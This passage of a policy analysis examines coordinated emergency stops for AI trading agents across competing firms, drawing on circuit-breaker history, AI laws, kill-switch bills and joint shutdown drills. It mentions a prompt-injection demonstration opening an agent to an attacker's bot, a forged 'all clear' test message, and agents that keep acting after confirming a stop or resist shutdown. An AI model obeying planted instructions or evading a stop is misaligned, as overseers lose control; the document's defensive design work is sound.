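American exchanges at first halted trading separately. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 per cent. Shares traded mainly in New York, while futures on the S&P 500 index traded in Chicago, and large investors sold in both places. The next day, shares in many large companies stopped trading in New York. Shortly after noon the Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspended its S&P 500 futures, partly because of a rumour that the New York Stock Exchange was about to close. New York stayed open, and Chicago resumed trading within the hour.

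The Chicago exchange had to guess what the New York exchange would do, much as a reseller must guess about its rivals. In January 1988 a presidential task force led by the banker Nicholas Brady reported that shares, index futures and options were in effect one market, and recommended, among other things, halts that covered all three together. By October 1988 the two exchanges had matching rules, which their regulators had approved. A fall of 250 points in the Dow would stop trading for an hour, and a fall of 400 points for two hours.

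Those rules dealt with the whole market, so a single share could still collapse on one exchange while another paused it, as happened on 6 May 2010. In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule for the largest companies. If a share in the S&P 500 moved 10 per cent within five minutes, every US exchange had to pause it for five minutes. Price bands, which cover all exchanges today, later replaced this rule.

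The rule took about five weeks, which is quick for a regulator. The SEC could close an obvious gap between exchanges without waiting for a complete explanation of the crash. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the staffs of the two regulators did not release their full findings until 30 September, and an advisory committee made its recommendations the following February.

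This path would be harder for an agent marketplace to follow. The exchanges were few and well known, and they already had regulators who could approve and enforce a common rule. Even so, they agreed to halt together only after a crash had shown the harm of halting separately.

### Europe's separate breakers

The European Union, mainly through a directive known as MiFID II, obliges trading venues to be able to halt or restrict trading when prices move sharply, but each venue sets its own thresholds. Guidelines from the securities regulator ESMA tell venues to base these thresholds on a statistical method and to consider factors such as how volatile and heavily traded an instrument is.

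The directive leaves coordination to public authorities. When a venue that matters for trading in an instrument halts that trading, it must notify its national regulator, and regulators then decide whether other venues should halt too. A 2024 amendment required venues to publish the circumstances that lead to a halt and the principles behind their main settings. It also required ESMA to draft binding standards on how venues should design their circuit breakers.

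Regulators can hardly consult one another during a two-minute interruption. In practice, the arrangement relies on customers waiting for the main market to reopen, as they did when Xetra paused. The resellers' marketplace has no dominant seller whose price the others need, so separate breakers would probably let customers take the fault to a competitor.

### A market with no common stop

Crypto exchanges compete around the clock, and no rule makes them pause together. They also let customers trade with borrowed money. When a customer's collateral falls too low, the exchange's software closes the position by selling, which pushes the price down and can force more sales.

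On 10 October 2025 Donald Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, and crypto prices plunged. The data firm CoinGlass counted more than 19 billion dollars of forced closures of trading positions in 24 hours, affecting about 1.6 million traders. It said the true total was probably higher, because exchanges don't report every closure.

The exchanges handled the same shock differently. On Binance, the largest, a token called USDe that normally trades at about one dollar fell to about 65 cents, but it stayed close to a dollar on some other venues. Binance valued its customers' collateral at the price on its own market, so its software closed positions backed by tokens that were worth far more elsewhere. Binance later paid affected customers about $283 million. Hyperliquid, an exchange that runs on a blockchain, accounted for roughly $10 billion of the closures. When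 its normal forced sales couldn't cover the losses, it also closed some profitable traders' positions.

An exchange that closes traders' profitable positions protects itself but can spread the damage. A trader may hold a token on one exchange and bet against it on another, so that gains on either offset losses on the other. If the second exchange closes the bet, the trader is exposed to a fall in the token's price and may have to sell the token.

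An exchange that paused alone would have trapped its customers while prices moved elsewhere, so each had a reason to stay open. Nobody can say how much a joint pause would have saved, because the tariff threat was real news and prices would have fallen anyway. The resellers also don't trade with borrowed money, so their losses would spread through orders and deposits instead. The closest parallel is Binance's use of its own price, since a marketplace that judged a fault by its own data alone could make the same mistake. A common rule could require several venues to share a reference.

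### What AI law requires now

Only seven of the forty instruments that Perez surveyed contain a binding duty or power to stop anything:

- the EU AI Act
- California's AI Transparency Act
- China's 2023 rules on generative AI and its 2026 rules on human-like AI services
- South Korea's framework acts on intelligent informatization and on AI
- Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence

The EU Act, the Korean informatization act and the Vietnamese law can be used to stop a running system. The other laws are mostly limited to suspending a service or ending its use. California's law, for example, requires a provider to withdraw a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the labels that mark content as AI-generated.

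In Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, so this power would not cover a purely financial cascade. Vietnam comes closer to having an authority order the halt. Developers and providers there must act on a serious incident, which can include suspending the system, and government agencies can also require a temporary suspension. An agency could perhaps send a separate order to each firm in a cascade, but the law has no procedure for stopping them together.

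Perez found no instrument that requires firms sharing a deployment to cooperate in a stop. He also found none that provides for a halt at several points at once, such as the model, the operator's software and the tools it uses. Different companies often control these, and stopping one can leave another running.

The EU AI Act has rules for stopping an individual system, but they fall short of stopping a cascade. Article 14 requires *high-risk* systems, those used in listed areas such as hiring and credit scoring, to let a human overseer bring them to a safe halt. Article 20 requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules, and to inform the firms that distribute and use it. Article 26(5) requires a *deployer*, an organisation that uses the system, to suspend its own use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, and then to inform the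 provider and the authorities.

If B suspended its agent under Article 26(5), nobody would have to warn C and D, which trade with B but may use different systems. Article 25(4) requires providers to have written agreements with the suppliers of their components, but those agreements don't have to cover stopping. An agent that buys servers would probably not count as high-risk in any case. An EU amendment has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

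### Three bills in Congress

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Democrat Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026 with Republican Nathaniel Moran. It would require large providers to keep the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off users and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime.

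The bill covers systems that cost more than 100 million dollars in computing power to develop, and only if the company offers the technology to others and earns at least 500 million dollars a year from it. The resellers would fall well outside these limits. An order also requires that a *covered incident* has already occurred. An unintended action qualifies if it kills at least ten people or causes at least 100 million dollars of economic damage, but the resellers' whole cascade costs 5 million. The definition also includes a system that resists shutdown, hides what it is doing or pursues a goal nobody intended. A's agent did none of these, because it bought servers as instructed and only got the quantity wrong.

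The Secretary's order would go to "the covered entity at issue", which means one company. It could still stop several operators by accident. If all five resellers ran their agents on one provider's model, shutting that model down would halt all five, along with all the provider's unrelated customers. If each reseller used a different model, four would keep running. Even a complete shutdown wouldn't recall orders that agents had already sent.

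The AI Emergency Button Act would require developers of advanced models to install a kill switch. But its Senate sponsor, John Kennedy, would leave the decision to use it to the companies, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 16 September 2026, Rand Paul blocked Kennedy's attempt to pass the bill quickly and proposed a committee to study the risks instead, which Kennedy refused. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that Tom Kean Jr introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in the House on 24 September.

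The Stop Rogue AI Act deals with the networks where agents operate. It would direct NIST, the US standards agency, to write guidance on finding agents, checking who runs them, monitoring them and revoking their access (Office of Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). Federal agencies and contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and use agents. Other firms could choose whether to follow the guidance.

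| Measure | Who would act | Does it reach a stop shared by several operators? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing one system | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 20 | The system's provider | Only firms using that provider's system |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The organisation using the system | No, only its own use |
| AI Kill Switch Act | One provider, on a government order | Only if the operators share its model |
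| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | Only if the operators share its model |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | The organisation whose network it is | No, but it could show whom to contact |

The last entry would have helped Hugging Face, which stopped July's intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. With verified identities on the resellers' marketplace, B would know which firm to warn.

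None of the three bills had become law by early October. Separate talks on a bipartisan safety bill had also stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce one before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

### Stopping too much

Paul objected that a broad mandate could reach search engines and medical software. Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio told ITPro that a sudden shutdown could also disrupt every business that relies on the model. He feared economic harm if officials used the switch too readily or without clear standards. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* also raises the question of whether the software vendor or the customer's own managers should decide.

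These are strong objections to shutting down a widely used model, but a marketplace pause affects far less. It would hold orders between agents on one platform for a few minutes, and members would know in advance who could start it. Legislation can also allow measures short of shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act would have officials consider slower output, restricted functions and backup systems, as well as the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Perez would go further and have every emergency order name the activity to stop, give reasons and expire after a short period unless officials show that the order is still needed.

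Another risk is misuse. A critic quoted by Computer Weekly warned that criminals might steal a shutdown button, fake an order or demand a ransom. The marketplace would have to authenticate every stop message and check that the sender has the right to issue it. It should also keep that check out of the agents' reach, as Perez recommends. Requiring two votes gives some protection, since a thief would need credentials from two firms.

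### Operators beyond the rule

The same critic noted that no American order can reach open or foreign copies of a model. This matters more in the assurance game, where a stop that binds four resellers achieves nothing if E keeps trading. In the prisoner's dilemma the same stop still helps, because each of the four loses 800,000 dollars instead of 1,000,000, and E loses 600,000.

But E does better than the firms that obey, so others will want to leave. If D also left, its loss would fall from $800,000 to $700,000, while the three remaining members would each lose $900,000. Firms are then tempted to leave the agreement for the same reason they are tempted to refuse to halt.

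The marketplace can remove most of this advantage by making halting on the signal a condition of entry, wherever the operator or its model comes from. E could still sell elsewhere but would lose the marketplace's customers. A legal duty helps when there are several marketplaces, since one with a strict stop might otherwise lose sellers to one without. The law could then require every marketplace above a certain size to have a stop and to pass the signal on to the others. That would cover small resellers without making each one deal with a regulator.

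Even if halting were compulsory, operators would need to be able to do it. ITPro cites a survey by the software firm Kiteworks in which 79 per cent of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisations had no tested way to shut down a running agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security products, so it benefits from alarming figures, but a compulsory stop would have gaps even if the true share were much lower. A marketplace should test that each new member can pause its agents before admitting them.

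Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security told IT Brew that a universal switch is close to impossible and that firms should control their own agents and keep hostile ones out. He is probably right about a switch for all AI, but the resellers need one only for firms that trade with one another. Each firm would also use its own controls to carry out the pause.

### A threshold that ages badly

A fixed threshold in a rule can become outdated as conditions change. The 250-point threshold of 1988 was about 12 per cent of the Dow at the time, but as the index rose, 250 points became a smaller percentage of it. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but the Dow kept rising. On 27 October 1997 a fall of 350 points, about 4.5 per cent, halted trading, and a second halt at 550 points ended the day early. The exchanges switched to percentages the following year.

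Limits based on order counts would become outdated even faster if agents sent ten times as many messages as they do now. A limit set as a multiple of normal traffic adjusts automatically, though it could still become unsuitable if the agents' behaviour changed. The law could require each marketplace to have a stop and to honour signals from the others, and leave the limit itself to a rule that the marketplace must review every year. The AI Kill Switch Act similarly requires the Secretary to update its definitions of covered companies and technology annually.

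## Checking that everyone has halted, and reopening

When a stop signal obliges every reseller to pause, one of them can gain by secretly selling while its rivals are closed. This is free-riding again, except that the operator now has to hide it. Reid and colleagues expect a similar problem when agents share a limited resource, because an organisation that sets its agents to hold back soon loses out to those that don't. They therefore want the shared framework to enforce restraint.

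### What trading through a pause is worth

By the earlier estimate, a reseller that closes for an hour while its rivals stay open loses 147,000 dollars of trade. If the loss shrinks in proportion, five minutes costs it 12,250 dollars. So if E secretly trades through a five-minute pause, it can take 49,000 dollars from the other four and keep 2,500 of its own, a gain of 51,500 dollars. E gains this much only if it has enough stock to serve everyone and the cascade ends even though E keeps trading. If all five have to stop, E's trading keeps the cascade going and costs E far more than it gains.

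The marketplace can remove most of the gain by refusing transactions during the pause. E can then sell only through direct contracts or another platform. If a fifth of the trade can move to those channels, the gain falls to $10,300.

Let *G* be the gain, π the chance of detection and *F* the penalty. Trading on stops being worthwhile when

π × F > G, which gives F > G / π.

The table gives the smallest penalty that removes the gain, in dollars:

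| Chance of detection | Five minutes, marketplace refuses trades | Five minutes, it doesn't | One hour, it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11,400 | 57,200 | 687,000 |
| 50% | 20,600 | 103,000 | 1,236,000 |
| 20% | 51,500 | 257,500 | 3,090,000 |
| 5% | 206,000 | 1,030,000 | 12,360,000 |

A deposit of 200,000 dollars is therefore enough to deter cheating in a five-minute pause if the marketplace catches at least 26 per cent of breaches, or about 5 per cent if it also refuses trades. Without that refusal, the deposit can't deter cheating in a pause longer than about 19 minutes, even if every breach is caught. Longer pauses need larger deposits or the threat of expulsion.

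Mistaken findings weaken the penalty as a deterrent, because the marketplace may penalise a reseller even if it halted. If the probability of this is ε, the condition becomes (π − ε) × F > G. With a 50 per cent chance of detection and a 5 per cent chance of a mistake, the penalty needed in the second column rises from 103,000 dollars to about 114,000. An honest reseller then expects to lose about 5,700 dollars in every pause.

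### What each kind of evidence can detect

Clock errors are one source of mistaken findings. Suppose the pause starts at 10:00:00 and E's log shows a sale at 10:00:02. If E's clock runs three seconds fast, the sale came before the pause. For trades on its own platform, the marketplace can settle this by using the time it receives each order. For direct sales, the resellers need to set their clocks from a common source, and the rule has to allow for any remaining error and for the time a halt takes to work. That allowance should be short, because if every reseller used all of a 35-second allowance, a real cascade would cost the group another 292,000 dollars.

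A common clock can't reveal a sale that nobody recorded, so the logs matter. Reid and colleagues propose a shared log that shows any tampering, in which each participant signs the record of what its own agents did with a code that others can check but only that participant could have made. The signature commits the firm to its own account, but they point out that it doesn't prove that an action took place. E could still sign a false time or leave a sale out.

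The marketplace can make it harder for resellers to falsify times in their logs. Each log entry can include a short code computed from the entry before it, and each reseller can hand over its latest code when the pause begins. E then can't insert a sale into the earlier part of its log without creating a mismatch with the code the marketplace already holds.

An omitted sale can be detected only if the other party also records it. When B sells to C, both sign, so both would have to lie to hide the sale. Outside customers sign nothing, and one that obtained servers during a pause has little reason to complain. The marketplace could use the forfeited deposit to reward customers who report such sales. It could also send test orders to each reseller's direct sales channel. If a cheating reseller accepts half the orders it gets from strangers, one test order has a 50 per cent chance of catching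 it, and three have an 87.5 per cent chance. A reseller that sells only to customers it already knows would escape this test.

E might also pause its registered agents and trade through new ones under another name. A shared identity system would let any counterparty check which firm is behind each agent. Reid and colleagues consider such a system a foundation for tracing any failure between firms. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo based on a 2026 workshop, also calls for standard agent identifiers. But software vendors may adopt incompatible identity systems, and Reid and colleagues say that no institution clearly has the job of connecting them.

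Identity checks also don't detect a salesperson taking an order by telephone, so the marketplace's rules should say whether that counts as cheating. Letting staff sell stock they already hold to outside customers would keep a hospital supplied without passing the fault to another reseller's agents, but it would favour the firm with the most sales staff.

Some breaches are unintentional. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security firm Zenity Labs planted instructions that made an agent open a chat connection, letting an attacker's Telegram bot send it messages. An agent with such a link could keep dealing during a pause while its operator signed a log that it believed was complete. Penalties can't deter an operator that doesn't know about the breach, so it works better to restrict each agent to a list of approved connections and test whether an outsider can get it to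 use any others.

### The race to reopen

When a five-minute pause ends, each reseller has waiting orders worth about 2,500 dollars. If all five reopen together, each serves its own customers. If E reopens a few seconds early and takes nine in ten of its rivals' waiting orders, it earns 11,500 dollars. The other four expect this, so each would rather open slightly before E, and E slightly before them. If they all keep reasoning this way, the pause shrinks to almost nothing. Real firms probably wouldn't reason that far, but they would quickly learn to reopen early after losing a few races.

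Separate restarts also bring back the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic reseller opens first. If each of the five resellers has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly believing that the fault is fixed, at least one will believe it 41 per cent of the time. Requiring everyone to agree would let a reseller that has fallen behind on its deliveries keep the whole market closed. A reasonable compromise is for the marketplace to reopen everyone at a fixed time unless two resellers report a specific unresolved fault.

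Stock exchanges avoid the race by reopening with a single auction, as Xetra does after an interruption. The exchange picks the price at which the most shares can change hands, and because all the matching orders trade together, traders gain little from being first. If the orders don't balance, the exchange can extend the pause to let more orders arrive.

The marketplace could reopen trade in identical servers the same way. Suppose these orders are waiting:

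| Price in dollars | Servers customers would buy | Servers resellers would sell | Servers traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 | 260 | 120 | 120 |
| 5,000 | 210 | 200 | 200 |
| 5,200 | 150 | 240 | 150 |

Without A's mistaken order for 400 servers, the auction price is 5,000 dollars. A's agent will place that order at any of these prices, and with it included, buyers want 550 servers even at 5,200 dollars, while sellers offer 240. The marketplace therefore extends the pause, and the shortage of 310 servers gives staff a good reason to look at the largest order. An auction wouldn't suit products that differ between resellers. For those, the marketplace could release the waiting orders in a random sequence, which also removes the advantage of speed.

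### How Anthropic's Fable 5 came back

An auction sets the price and timing of a restart, but it doesn't establish whether the fault is fixed. The return of Anthropic's Fable 5 shows what can happen when nobody has agreed in advance on the conditions for a system to resume.

The US government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The letter gave no details of the security concern, so Anthropic had to rely on its understanding that the government had learned of a way around the model's safeguards.

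The conditions for a return then became clear one at a time. Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the bypass. Press reports cited by Perez describe a loosening of the restrictions on the related Mythos model by 26 June and a commitment to protocols for future releases. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June. The next day Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's app, developer platform and coding and office tools, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). McCann's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026) counts 19 days of suspension and warns business customers that the return came with new safeguards and access rules.

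Perez describes this as a structured reopening, which current rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect. None of the forty instruments he surveyed fully sets out when a stopped system may resume. The case is an imperfect model for the resellers, because Anthropic closed alone while its competitors kept selling. It was not in a race and had every reason to meet the conditions quickly.

On 16 October 2026 the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of highly capable AI agents, including conditions for restarting them. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, an operator should confirm before restarting agents that its monitoring, logging, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms all work, and should resume only if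 senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. Requiring leaders to be satisfied is sensible within one laboratory but weak among competing firms, because each firm's leaders lose money until they are.

The resellers could turn these practices into a fixed sequence:

1. Each reseller confirms that its monitoring, logs and stop mechanism work, and A also shows that its agent now reads the correct spending limit.
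2. The marketplace lets pairs of firms correct or cancel disputed orders by agreement.
3. It runs the auction and reopens everyone at a quarter of normal speed.
4. It restores full speed if the number of orders between resellers stays normal for ten minutes.

If A can't pass the first step, the others shouldn't have to wait for it. But A is then the only one closed and loses customers, which gives it a reason to claim that its fault is fixed. The marketplace should test A's agent with a sample order above the limit instead of taking A's word.

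### A joint drill

The resellers won't know whether any of this works until they practise it. In November 2026, Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposed a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders its agents to stand down, then checks that they have stopped acting and can no longer reach its systems. The article argues that agents must drill together. It cites the July attack on Hugging Face, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

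In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky describes how to run such a test at a single network operator. An employee asks an agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including a queued account update and a pending message to a supplier, then withdraws permission halfway through. Someone else checks whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials stopped working, any helper tasks ended and the logs recorded it all.

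In both proposals, the person who orders the halt has authority over the agents. Nobody has authority over all five firms' agents, so the drill has to change. The resellers, the marketplace and an outside evaluator should all take part, along with any second platform where the resellers trade. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared test environment for joint exercises, since a firm that simulates its rivals' agents has to guess how they work. The evaluator plants A's mistaken order there without telling the resellers when, and a different reseller sends the stop signal each time, so the others have to act on a rival's message.

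The evaluator times four stages:

| Stage | Starts | Ends | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The evaluator plants the order | One reseller's monitoring raises an alarm | 60 seconds |
| Decision | The alarm | A named employee orders the signal | 240 seconds |
| Sending | The employee's order | All five resellers acknowledge the signal | 5 seconds |
| Last transaction | The final acknowledgement | The last order, payment or cancellation by any agent | 30 seconds |

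The limits are demanding. They add up to 335 seconds, by which time a real cascade would have cost the group $2.8 million of its $5 million. In July, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, the UK's AI Security Institute took up to an hour to end the runs and isolate the machines after noticing unusual data transfers in one of its tests, even though it was dealing only with its own systems.

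The last stage matters because an acknowledgement is weak evidence that a firm's agents have stopped. A hypothetical example in Eurasia Review describes a logistics system whose main interface confirms the stop while a helper agent keeps changing shipments through a separate service. The drill should therefore fail if any agent transacts after the limit, even if the other four firms stopped immediately. It should also fail if a queued action runs later, if two firms' logs of the same order don't match, or if anyone reopens before the joint restart. Passing this drill is harder than passing five separate ones. If each reseller passes alone 95 per cent of the time, and their failures are independent, all five pass together only 77 per cent of the time.

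Tsipursky adds a test of whether the agent obeys a false instruction in a document. The natural version for several firms is to put a forged "all clear" in a supplier's message during the pause. An agent that resumes trading in response fails, because only the marketplace should be able to end the pause.

The marketplace should publish only whether the group passed and give each firm its own times privately, because a public ranking would show everyone which firm to wait for.

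A drill shows how long a reseller's staff need to decide when no money is at stake, but not whether the reseller would send the signal when doing so costs it 200,000 dollars. If staff decide within three minutes in drills but take eight over a real alarm, the extra time may mean that the evidence was less clear, or that the firm was waiting for a rival to act first.
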